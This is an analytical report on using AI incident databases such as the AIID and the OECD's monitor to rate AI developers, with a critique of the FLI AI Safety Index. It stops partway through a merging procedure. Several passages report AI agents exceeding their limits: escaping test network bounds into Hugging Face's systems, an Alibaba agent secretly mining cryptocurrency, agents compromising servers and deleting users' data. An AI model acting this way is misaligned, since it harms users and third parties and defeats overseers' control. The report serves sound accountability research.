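# Using AI incident databases as evidence for rating individual AI developers

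## What AI incident databases record and what a company rating needs from them

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about events in which an artificial intelligence system played a part in some harm, such as a driverless car killing a pedestrian or a face-recognition match leading police to arrest the wrong person. Someone, usually a journalist, reports the event, and people or software turn the report into a structured entry with a date, a summary and labels. Most entries start from news because official channels yield so little. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) found that as of May 2026 only the European Union, California and (from 2027) New York had laws making AI companies report incidents, and none of those laws requires publication of the reports.

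Organisations that grade AI companies on safety have reason to use incident databases, which are among the few accounts of harm that the companies did not write themselves. The databases list individual events, so how well a rater can use them to compare companies depends on what the entries contain and who wrote them.

### Four databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit an article, and human editors then decide whether it describes a new event, belongs with one already on file or falls outside the database's scope. Few people do this work. The AIID's *About* page credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with submitting 902 new incidents, and the next named contributor with 93.

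The AI Incident Database gives each incident a number. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counts 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026, and the database's *AI software developers* listing shows that the numbering had reached at least 1823 by late November. The true number of incidents is probably a little lower, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates (Atherton and McGregor, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, 2026). Each entry has a title, a description of about 500 characters, a date, the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties, the systems involved and the attached reports. These core fields do not include severity. Optional classification schemes from outside groups add details about harms and causes.

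The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses software for nearly all of this work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and passes on clusters of AI-related stories. OpenAI's language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither, group similar ones, and write the title, summary and labels from three of the articles. In early December 2026, AIM showed about 19,500 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the AIID's tally. The labels cover country, industry, affected groups, type of harm, severity and the task the AI system performed, but there is no field for the company.

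AIM's methodology page no longer matches its data. The text is the same in December 2026 as it was in 2025. It gives the daily average of new entries as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. It describes three categories, but the explanations for current entries also mention "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". In November 2024, the OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models, and it has been relabelling earlier entries since. A rater who cites AIM should give the date of access and not assume that the page describes the software now running.

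The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent project that Charlie Pownall started in 2019. People curate it by hand from public sources, and it includes controversies as well as incidents, so its scope is wider than the AIID's. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the repository's entries as coded by risk, harm, sector, system and governance, but gives no count of records in its comparison. An older comparison, *Why We Need to Know More* (2022), shows that the repository listed a system's operator where the AIID listed its developer. The operator may be a police force or a hospital, in which case anyone rating AI developers has to find the developer's name elsewhere.

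The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID, so it lacks any that the AIID missed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology use a language model to classify each incident by cause, by two levels of risk category, by risk level under the EU AI Act and by severity across ten types of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* also displays the alleged entities and a confidence rating. As of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The team had just compared possible replacements with two human reviewers on ten incidents, and planned to reclassify the whole set with a newer model.

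AIM uses OpenAI's models to generate its labels, and MIT uses an Anthropic model. Almost any rating of AI companies would include both OpenAI and Anthropic. This need not bias the labels, but a rater who uses them should disclose that they were generated by models from companies being rated.

### Reports, records, incidents and hazards

A report is one article or document, a record is one entry in a database, and an incident is the event itself. One incident can have several reports. For example, suppose a local newspaper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator later opens an inquiry. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, the regulator's notice counts as a further report on the same incident.

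Some records, called composite records here, cover far more than one event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found twelve records: six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite narratives, one of which relied on OpenAI's own statement about its users. They estimated that the twelve records represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, presumably almost all from the composites.

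The word "incident" also depends on who is using it. The AIID and the OECD define it as follows.

| | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system | An event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm |
| Harms that qualify | Physical, psychological, financial, reputational, political and environmental harm, and interference with civil liberties | Injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment |
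| Harm that nearly happened | An incident, if something outside the system prevented the harm | A hazard |
| Harm that has not happened but could | An "issue", which editors keep apart from incidents | A hazard, if the harm is plausible |

Atherton and McGregor illustrate near harm with a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. The AIID counts this as an incident, but under the OECD's definition it is a hazard because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. The robot's manufacturer would therefore have one incident in the AIID and none in the OECD's database. If the robot had detected the fault and shut itself down, the AIID would usually not count the event at all, but it could still be a hazard under the OECD's wording.

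AIM's software does not always follow the OECD's definition, either. One record dated 1 December 2026 combines a story about OpenAI's GPT-6 models breaking into a simulated company network during a test in the United Kingdom with one about attackers using AI to disrupt real government services in Canada. AIM labels the whole record an incident. The AIID's editors would normally exclude the British test, because their guide rules out security demonstrations that harm nobody, and the test does not seem to have caused harm under the OECD's definition. A rater who relied on the label would count a breach in a test environment against OpenAI.

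Many of the records in AIM's total are hazards. Of seventeen records from that same day at the top of the monitor's list, six were hazards, including a forecast of falling asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to launch a data centre into orbit. A rater who wants to count only harm that has already occurred has to filter out the hazards first.

### One death in two databases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had given him information about methods and at times discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI has argued that he misused the product.

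The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists this case as *Incident 1192*. The title and description use "allegedly" and "reportedly" throughout, as the editors' guide requires for a pending lawsuit. The record names OpenAI as both alleged developer and alleged deployer, includes minors among the harmed parties, and attaches nine reports. Under the guide, products such as ChatGPT go in a separate field for implicated systems. In a note on the record, the editors explain that they used the date of the death rather than the date of the lawsuit, 26 August, and state when the conversations reportedly began.

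AIM's record, the OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), is dated late August, when the news broke. A language model wrote everything in it except the articles. The two-sentence summary names OpenAI. The harm types are physical (death) and psychological, and the affected group is children. The severity field reads "AI incident", which distinguishes the event from a hazard but does not indicate how serious it was. The record also lists more than thirty news articles, many of them from Spanish-language outlets, each with its own explanation. The explanation for the whole record starts from what the lawsuit alleges but ends by stating as fact that the system's use directly or indirectly led to harm. Several of the explanations for individual articles go further and state that ChatGPT's use directly led to the death, which is the point in dispute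 between the family and the company.

AIM also holds a second record of the same case, the OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), which collects November coverage of OpenAI's reply to the suit. The second record probably exists because AIM adds new articles to an event for only four days, according to the OECD's methodology page, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry.

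### What a rater needs

These databases were built for purposes other than comparing companies. The AIID exists to help researchers and developers avoid repeating other people's failures. The OECD wants AIM to help policymakers and practitioners understand the risks and harms of AI systems and eventually to reveal patterns in those risks and harms. The MIT team offers standardised data for tracking trends.

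The AIID's editors record public allegations without ruling on each one. The OECD warns that it does not itself check the outside news reports in AIM and cannot guarantee that the information is correct or complete. It adds that including an item is not an endorsement, and that nobody should report AIM's contents as the official views of the OECD or its members. So "the OECD recorded five incidents at company X" is too strong. It would be more accurate to write that AIM's software found news coverage of five events and classed them as incidents.

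To compare companies, a rater needs records with a named company, one count per event, comparable severity ratings, a measure of exposure and a known evidence status.

Many incident records don't name the company whose model was involved. Of the seventeen AIM records from 1 December, eleven were incidents, and the summaries of only three named the company (Google, xAI and OpenAI). One of the three was the simulated network. The other eight summaries, on subjects such as fake celebrity photographs and a licence-plate reader, named no AI developer. A single day is a small sample, but the AIID has the same problem. When nobody has identified the maker of a tool, its editors enter a generic class such as "AI software developers", and under the guide, they should not infer OpenAI, Anthropic or Google from general market prevalence. This rule is sound, but it leaves incidents with an unidentified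 model out of every company's count, and some companies may have more incidents left out than others.

Counting each event once is difficult because the count depends on the database and on what is counted. The Raine case is one incident in the AIID but two records in AIM. The AIID lists nine reports on it, while AIM's first record alone lists more than thirty articles. A rater who counts articles is largely measuring press attention.

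Comparable severity ratings are even rarer. The AIID's core fields do not grade harm, and AIM's severity label on the Raine record only distinguishes incidents from hazards. MIT's ten scores come from a model whose human benchmark is weak, since the two reviewers in the pilot reached only "fair" agreement on severity.

Exposure means the amount of use during which harm could have occurred, measured in users, conversations or miles driven. None of the four databases has a field for it. Suppose company A has 40 incidents and 800 million users, and company B has 10 incidents and 50 million users. A has four times as many incidents, but B has 20 per 100 million users against A's 5. This comparison still assumes that harms at both companies are equally likely to be publicly recorded. Mengesha and colleagues make the general point that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how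 widely a system is used and how often it does harm per use. Atherton and McGregor warn against presenting AIID counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and an account of coverage bias. They add that a company's high count may reflect a broad range of products or past tagging habits.

A rater also needs to know the evidence status of a claim, meaning whether it is an allegation in a lawsuit, a company's admission, a settlement or a court's finding. In the AIID, this information is in the text of the title, description and attached reports, so someone has to read them. AIM's software writes its summary once, when an event enters the monitor, so a later ruling will not necessarily change it. After reviewing more than 750 incidents, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues concluded in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025) that doubt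 about causes, extent of harm and the systems involved is unavoidable in this kind of reporting.

### Which company?

Even a record that names a company may not name the one being rated. Up to three organisations can be involved in a single AI product. The model developer trained the model. The product provider sells or offers the product that people use to access the model, under its own name. The deployer used the system under its own authority when the harm occurred. For example, a hospital might deploy a software firm's note-taking product, which runs on an AI laboratory's model. The AIID has two fields for these three roles, and the European Union's 2024 AI Act divides them differently.

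| Role | AIID field | EU AI Act term |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Alleged developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model, for models of that kind |
| Product provider | No field of its own: alleged developer if it built or supplied the system, alleged deployer if it operated it, sometimes both | Provider of an AI system; "downstream provider" if it builds an AI model into the system |
| Deployer | Alleged deployer, which also takes in scammers, hackers and private users | Deployer, which leaves out people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes |

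The AIID's developer field deliberately covers anyone who built, trained, supplied or materially produced the technology. It can include both software firms and AI laboratories, and it does not distinguish between them. Incident 1658, about invented legal authorities in court filings, lists the legal-technology company Iqidis as a developer and a law firm as a deployer. If the tool ran on another company's model, the record does not list that company.

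The AIID uses "deployer" differently from the EU AI Act. One AIID record covers a $6.34 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in which hackers misused the exchange's internal AI tool. Its listed deployers include the hackers and the government of North Korea, and Binance appears as a harmed party. The Raine record lists OpenAI as the deployer. Under the Act, OpenAI would be the provider in a case like that, and a teenager talking to a chatbot at home would not be a deployer. A rater who assumes the two definitions match will therefore give OpenAI the wrong role in one of the best-known cases on file. It is safer to record all three roles separately for each incident, and to leave a role blank where the reports do not establish who filled it.

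## How company safety ratings use incidents now

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appears to be the only one of the main public ratings of AI companies that scores them on a record of harm. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It published the fourth edition of the index, Summer 2026, in July.

### How the index works

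The index grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. It has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, outside research and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. They organized the evidence by indicator, with an entry for each company. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then read it and gave the companies a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domain scores for an overall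 score. Anthropic came first with 2.66 and Mistral last with 0.33.

Incidents belong to the Current Harms domain, which has nine indicators. Four are results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for AI models. Three cover user privacy, watermarking of AI-generated content, and whether outsiders can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. The last two, "Military Use of AI" and "Major Safety Incidents & Response", are new in this edition.

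### The incident indicator

The incident indicator covers publicly reported safety incidents that involve a company's AI products and in which "serious potential or actual harm occurred". It also covers how the company responded, both in each case and in general. The Future of Life Institute says it includes the indicator because real-world failures are the final test of a company's safety measures. A record of these failures shows whether the company's systems caused harm, whether the company was open about it and whether it fixed the problem, which helps check the company's claims about its own safety.

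This is a good reason to have such an indicator, but the definition is loose. It includes "potential" harm, so it covers events that the OECD would class as hazards. It also puts the harm and the response under one heading, with no rule for weighing one against the other.

The entry on the Tumbler Ridge school shooting shows how experts could rate the same incident differently. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the Canadian town. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the suspect's ChatGPT conversations months earlier and recommended telling the police, but the company only banned the account. The suspect opened a second one, which OpenAI did not detect. After the attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company loosened its criteria for referring users to the police and promised Canadian officers a direct contact. One expert might mark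 OpenAI down heavily for the original decision, and another might give it a lot of credit for the reforms. Separate scores for harm and response could at least show where the two disagreed.

The indicator's evidence sheet has 16 entries, counting five related lawsuits over Character.AI's chatbots as one. The table sorts the entries by kind and includes each company's grade for the whole Current Harms domain.

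| Company | Entries on the incident sheet | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misuse the company disclosed itself: cyber-espionage using Claude Code. Press reports: possible role of Claude in a US strike on a school in Iran | B- |
| OpenAI | Lawsuits: the deaths of two users, one of them Adam Raine. Criminal cases: poisonings in South Korea, shootings at Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University | C |
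| Google DeepMind | Lawsuits: five over Character.AI's chatbots, one over a user's suicide after conversations with Gemini | C |
| Meta | Lawsuit by the state of New Mexico: minors' access to romantic and sexual chatbots | D- |
| xAI | Press and research findings, and a lawsuit: sexualised images made with Grok, some of them of children | F |
| DeepSeek | Security lapse that outside researchers found: an open database with users' chats. Attack on the company: a cyberattack that made it limit registrations | D- |
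| Z.ai | Finding by a Chinese government body: collecting more data than users had authorised | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Training-run event in a research paper: an AI agent mined cryptocurrency without permission | C- |
| Mistral | Attack on the company: theft of source code | F |

These are different kinds of evidence. The Alibaba event apparently harmed nobody outside the company. During training, the agent probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining. The company's firewall detected it, and the researchers described the event in their own paper. DeepSeek and Mistral were the victims of the two attacks on companies, and the sheet does not describe any harm done by their models. Those attacks may be relevant to a security rating, but a rater interested in harm from AI products should leave them out.

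The Meta entry has a different problem, which is that it cites a verdict that is weak evidence about the company's AI. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. The sheet quotes New Mexico's announcement of the verdict, which refers to Meta's platforms but not its chatbots. Meta had also asked the judge to bar any mention of AI chatbots from the trial. One of the experts still cited the verdict when grading the company.

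### How the institute chose the entries

The institute's staff picked the entries by hand. Their methodology chapter mentions consistent search protocols but does not explain how they looked for incidents or what made one "major". The sheet omits many incidents, including two listed on the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page: a lawyer's use of invented court cases from ChatGPT in 2023, and North Korean workers' use of AI-generated identities to get jobs at Western companies. The staff may have judged these harms not serious enough, but readers can't check this because the staff stated no threshold.

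They also seem to have treated disclosed misuse unevenly. The sheet lists Anthropic's own report of the espionage campaign as an incident but does not list similar reports from Google and OpenAI, though the institute had come across both. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an evidence sheet for an older indicator in the information-sharing domain, lists Google's January 2025 report on misuse of Gemini as an example of transparency. The 2026 index praises OpenAI for regularly reporting malicious uses that it has disrupted. The same kind of disclosure can therefore help one company in one domain and hurt another in a different domain.

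Only the Mistral entry cites an incident database, through a record in the OECD's AIM titled *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). The institute copied AIM's summary almost word for word, including the judgement that the theft involved significant harm to intellectual property, but left off the "AI generated" label. OpenAI's models write AIM's summaries, so the experts grading Mistral were probably reading text written by a competitor's model without knowing it.

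AIM has another record, from two weeks earlier, that fits the indicator better. According to the OECD's *French AI Chatbot Mistral Amplifies State-Sponsored Disinformation* (2026), NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found that Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda in more than half of the tests. That record concerns something Mistral's product did and predates the 3 June cut-off, but it is not on the sheet.

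Some of the dates on the sheet are wrong. It dates the cyberattack on DeepSeek to January 2026 but cites an article from January 2025. The article's date is correct, since Reuters (2025) reported on 27 January 2025 that DeepSeek was limiting registrations because of an attack. The mistake makes an event that is older than the previous edition of the index look new. The sheet also labels the Florida State shooting 2026, although the AI Incident Database dates it to 17 April 2025. That label may refer to the later investigation of OpenAI. The sheet also gives 2026 for the Raine lawsuit, which the family filed in August 2025.

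Alibaba Cloud's entry includes survey answers about emergency drills and the ability to withdraw a model quickly, but according to the index, Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey. The answers may belong to Z.ai, which did answer it and is praised in the index for its incident-response infrastructure. If so, the experts may have credited Alibaba with Z.ai's preparations.

Two events also appear under two indicators each. The incident sheet lists both the complaint about Z.ai's data collection, which is also on the privacy sheet, and the strike on the Iranian school, which is also on the military sheet. All three indicators are in Current Harms, so an expert could easily count the same event twice.

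### How much incidents affect the grades

The Current Harms grades reflect benchmark results as well as incidents. Mistral and xAI both received an F. Mistral's only incident was a theft from the company, but it had the worst average on all four benchmarks. The published criticism of xAI in this domain is mainly about the Grok images.

Comparing xAI with Google DeepMind gives some idea of how much incidents mattered. Google DeepMind got a C and xAI an F, even though the index lists the same average for both companies on three of the four benchmarks and a better one for xAI on the fourth. One of Google DeepMind's averages looks too low, since it is below all four of the category scores it should combine. The Future of Life Institute writes that documented harms lowered the grades of companies with otherwise strong benchmark results. But incidents may not explain the whole gap, since other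 practices differ too. Google DeepMind watermarks text and images, for instance, while the institute found no watermarking at xAI.

Nobody outside the institute can work out exactly how much incidents affected the grades. The experts graded whole domains, so there is no separate grade for incidents. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

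Equal weights give a rough idea of scale. If every expert had weighted the nine indicators equally, incidents would have made up one ninth of Current Harms, which is itself one sixth of the overall score:

1/9 × 1/6 = 1/54, or about 1.9%

If incidents made up 1/54 of the overall score, raising a company from F to A on them would add about 0.07 points (4.0 × 1/54). In the Summer 2026 results, that could have changed the order of only one pair of neighbouring companies, Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87). The true weight is somewhere between zero, if experts ignored incidents, and a sixth of the overall score, if they based the whole domain grade on them. It may also differ from company to company.

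Incidents probably make up a different share of Meta's overall score, because the index has no benchmark results for Meta's model, which leaves five indicators with evidence. If the weight is spread equally over those five, incidents make up 1/5 × 1/6, or 3.3%, of Meta's overall score, nearly twice their share for the other companies.

The institute says the Current Harms domain mostly measures benchmark results and how well safeguards resist attack, and quotes one expert who calls this "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". It adds that many real harms, such as suicides and AI-associated psychosis, are hard to measure, attribute or compare across companies, and that its benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the total. The bigger problem for a rater is that they may understate it by different amounts for different companies. An index could still rank companies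 fairly if it missed half of each one's incidents, but not if it missed a tenth of OpenAI's and nine tenths of Alibaba's.

### Counting incidents by developer

The MIT AI Incident Tracker instead counted all the incidents in the AIID by alleged developer. OpenAI had the largest share at 14%, followed by Meta at 10%. MIT notes that the developer is unknown in almost half of reported incidents.

The 14% is OpenAI's share of incidents since 2015 whose developer was one of the ten most frequently reported, not its share of all AI incidents.

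"Unknown" is probably one of the ten. If all ten were named companies, their shares would have to add up to 100%, so the eight below Meta would average 9.5% each, almost level with Meta, which is hard to believe. If "unknown" accounts for about 48% of the base, the other seven average 4%, which is much more plausible. On that reading, OpenAI's share of the incidents with a named developer in this group is 14/52, or about 27%. A rater who quoted 14% without explaining the base could mislead readers by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how they interpreted it.

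Even a correct figure for a developer's share of incidents would not measure its safety, because the share also depends on how many people use its products. OpenAI's incidents rose sharply in 2023, after ChatGPT launched publicly in November 2022, and at least part of that rise must reflect more people using it.

The current tracker no longer seems to offer this count. The main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, covers 1,600 incidents but lists no view by developer. The newer chart has an "entity" filter, but this separates incidents that an AI system caused from those that a human caused. The 14% and 10% are on an undated page that MIT has moved to an address marked "old", probably because of a redesign. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes new charts to replace the existing ones on the site. A rater who wants an up-to-date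 count will have to make one from the AIID's own developer field.

### Other scorecards

Other ratings of AI companies mostly assess plans and practices. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, rates the safety frameworks in which companies set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. In a study for SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. The scores measure what the frameworks commit each company to do. A company could earn credit for promising to disclose incidents, but a death that a lawsuit links to its chatbot would have no obvious place in such a score. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute still describes them as an analysis of published frameworks.

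eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions an April 2026 assessment from the University of California, Berkeley. That assessment is also about risk management, so it probably scores practices, not incidents.

AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what companies do to avert catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The institute uses AI Lab Watch's list of the companies' safety research as evidence for the existential safety domain, not for Current Harms. Stein-Perlman last updated the site on 15 September 2025, so it would not include incidents from 2026 in any case.

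## Choosing which records count and merging duplicates

The Future of Life Institute's incident sheet listed lawsuits over deaths, a theft of source code and a mishap during a training run under one heading, and did not state a rule for what belonged there. A rater can avoid this by writing down the inclusion rules before opening any company's records. A rater who has already seen the records can easily settle on a rule that happens to help or hurt a particular company.

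Mixing different kinds of records also makes the total hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, built an incident index from harms recorded in the AIID, companies' own reports of misuse they had blocked, and lawsuits. It calls the index "a very noisy signal", partly because the index doesn't separate near misses from actual harm.

### Five decisions to write down first

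| Decision | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm or hazard? | Count harm that has occurred. List near harm and hazards separately, and only if they concern something a company did | A central bank's general warning about AI: drop |
| Allegation or finding? | Keep both and label each | Parents' lawsuit against Google over Gemini in schools: keep, as alleged |
| Product failure or misuse? | Keep both, in separate counts | An AI agent deletes its user's database: failure. Attackers use an AI tool to steal data: misuse |
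| Safety test or real event? | Count a test only if it harmed someone outside the test | OpenAI's models break into a simulated network: drop. They break into another company's real systems: keep |
| Company as cause or as victim? | Count the record only if the company's own AI helped cause the harm | Theft of Mistral's source code: drop |

The first rule removes many records in the OECD's AIM. On 1 December 2026, for example, AIM logged as a hazard a warning from Denmark's central bank that AI increases cyber risk and market vulnerability in finance. The entry names no developer, product or act, so it is not evidence of any company's conduct, and a rater should exclude it even from a list of hazards. The day before, AIM had logged rumours that an unnamed AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, although experts and agencies found no evidence of it. Hazards are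 worth keeping only when a company did something specific, such as releasing a product with a known flaw.

The AIID needs filtering too, because its incidents include near misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. One of its optional classification schemes, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates near misses from harm. But when Paeth and colleagues described the scheme, it covered only 214 of more than 750 incidents, so the rater will have to label most of the others.

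Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, offer a screening test that a rater could borrow. They needed a clean list of incidents to check whether companies had warned, in their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, of the kinds of harm that later occurred. A language model read the summary of each AIM event and kept the event only if harm had occurred and an AI system had contributed to it. Spyware, ordinary malware and general IT failures did not qualify unless the summary said that AI was involved. The model had to quote the passage supporting its decision and give a reason. The test's weak point is its reliance on the summary, which another language model wrote from at most three articles.

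Misuse needs its own count because it is common and often can't be assigned to a company. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, 3,828 of 9,001 incidents (43%) fall under malicious actors and misuse. For 1,706 of those, the sources name no company that provided or deployed the system. Misuse shouldn't be left out altogether, though, since a developer's weak safeguards may have made it possible.

Their codebook separates intended use from misuse by how someone used the system, whether or not it worked properly. If the use matches the purpose the provider presents for the system, any harm from errors, bias or design counts as within that purpose. Using a working system to cause harm counts as misuse. A company has an interest in calling a harm misuse, as OpenAI did in the Raine case, so the rater should judge from the reported facts and use "unclear" when they don't settle the question.

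Safety tests are harder to sort than the table suggests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the network limits of an internal test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was a real event, although it began as a test. In other cases, a researcher prompts a public chatbot until it gives dangerous advice, and nobody is harmed. That result is useful evidence about the product, but it belongs with benchmark scores, because an index that already includes safety benchmarks would otherwise count the same weakness twice.

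The Hugging Face case also shows why the last rule depends on cause. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page lists OpenAI as developer, deployer and harmed party in that incident (number 1604). A rater who dropped every record that lists the company as a harmed party would leave out one of OpenAI's more serious incidents. In other cases, the company's AI harmed only the company. In incident 1803, for example, an OpenAI research agent reportedly compromised an internal chip-design server. A rater could reasonably list these cases separately, because they are evidence of how well the company controls its AI even though no outsider was harmed.

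### An evidence label for every record

Each record that passes the screen needs a label for how well established it is. Three labels cover most cases: alleged, acknowledged by the company, and found by a court or regulator.

"Alleged" covers lawsuits, complaints, open investigations and news reports that the company has not confirmed. A rater can count these records only as accusations. For example, a rater can write that parents in eight US states have sued Google over the effects of Gemini in schools, but cannot conclude from the suit that Gemini harmed pupils.

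The databases blur this distinction. The OECD's monitor labels the Gemini suit an incident because it describes "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)". Allmendinger and colleagues also treat a harm alleged in a lawsuit, complaint or investigation as reported. This is a sensible way to collect incidents, but it means an "incident" in either collection may be an unproven claim. If a case settles, the label stays "alleged" unless the company admits something in the settlement.

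"Acknowledged by the company" means that the company has said the event happened. On 30 July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' real systems during security tests. A rater can treat the break-ins as established, but the acknowledgement is not enough to establish who was at fault. Anthropic attributes the problem to a misunderstanding with its testing partner about internet access, whereas Fortune (2026) describes a misconfiguration by the partner, Irregular.

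The "Responded" tag on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627*, which covers one of these break-ins, can't replace this label. The tag presumably shows that the company has replied in public, but a reply can be a denial, so someone has to read it.

Companies rarely acknowledge incidents in their securities filings. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to filings from before and after the event and found that the company had reported the incident in only 33 cases (1.7%). Counting blog posts and press statements would add more acknowledgments. Still, if a rater deducts more for acknowledged incidents than for alleged ones, companies that stay silent will score better than companies that acknowledge incidents. Raters can more safely use the "acknowledged" or "alleged" label to limit what they claim about an event than to scale the penalty.

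"Found by a court or regulator" is the strongest label, but it covers only what the court or regulator decided. The $375 million verdict against Meta concerned its platforms, so it is not a finding about Meta's chatbots. A regulator's open inquiry still counts as an allegation, and an appeal court can reverse a verdict. The rater should therefore attach the label to a specific claim, with a date and the sentence that supports it. Allmendinger and colleagues applied a similar rule to all their labels, voiding any label whose quoted passage did not appear word for word in the source.

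Some good evidence fits none of the three labels. One incident in their data is based on a study by Stanford researchers, which found that speech-recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft had an average word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. No court had ruled on this, but it would be odd to treat a published measurement like an untested complaint. A rater who expects many such cases should add a fourth label, "independently documented", and use it only for evidence that others can check.

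### How the databases group reports

The AIID has grouped reports of the same incident under one incident number from the start. One reason, according to Sean McGregor's paper on the original design, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), is that people often disagree about how to characterise an incident fairly, so readers should see several accounts.

Writing a separate record for every event is impractical when a system repeatedly fails in the same way. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of a face-recognition system at a checkpoint, where editors would soon run out of time if they had to write up every misidentification. The paper therefore introduces the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already on file. Editors can group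 variants under the first incident, with identifiers such as AIID:100.3 for the third variant of incident 100.

A single numbered incident can therefore cover one harm or thousands. Paeth and colleagues note that the AIID has many separate entries for crashes involving the same vehicle models, and they expect even a low error rate in a popular chatbot to affect thousands of people. If editors write up crashes one by one and chatbot errors as a group, a carmaker will look worse than a chatbot company that caused as many harms.

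Where one incident ends and another begins is also a matter of judgement. The AI Incident Database gives separate numbers to two cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted a user's data: most of the files in a startup founder's home directory (1671) and a software engineer's production database (1672). The cases involve the same model and similar harms, but whether they share a cause depends on how much detail is used to compare them.

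AIM groups events automatically. According to the OECD's methodology page, the software turns the summary of each new event into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten existing events with the closest embeddings. It then uses a language model to determine whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, the new event becomes a separate record.

This comparison could in principle connect a verdict to a death from the year before, but AIM's four-day limit on adding articles makes that harder. A death, the lawsuit over it, the company's reply and the verdict could become four separate records, as the two records on Adam Raine suggest.

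AIM also makes the opposite mistake of merging unrelated events. One record from 1 December combines a simulated break-in in Britain with real attacks in Canada. The Canadian attacks apparently also have their own record from the same day, so they appear twice.

Mengesha and colleagues also ran their search for chatbots and self-harm on US cases in AIM, and found 8 matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite records, one case was left for 2024 and three for 2025. The increase was almost tenfold in the raw records and threefold, from a tiny base, in the cleaned ones. A rater who counted raw records would have overstated the 2025 figure by a factor of about 26. This is only one topic, and it attracts lawsuits and trend stories, so other kinds of harm may need less cleaning.

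### Merging records from several databases

Evaluators who use more than one database find more incidents but also get more duplicates. Allmendinger and colleagues published the full six-step procedure they used to combine the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and AIM.

1. **Pool.** Join records that share an AIID number or a link to the same article.
2. **Screen.** Apply the screening test described above to each AIM event that neither of the other databases covers.
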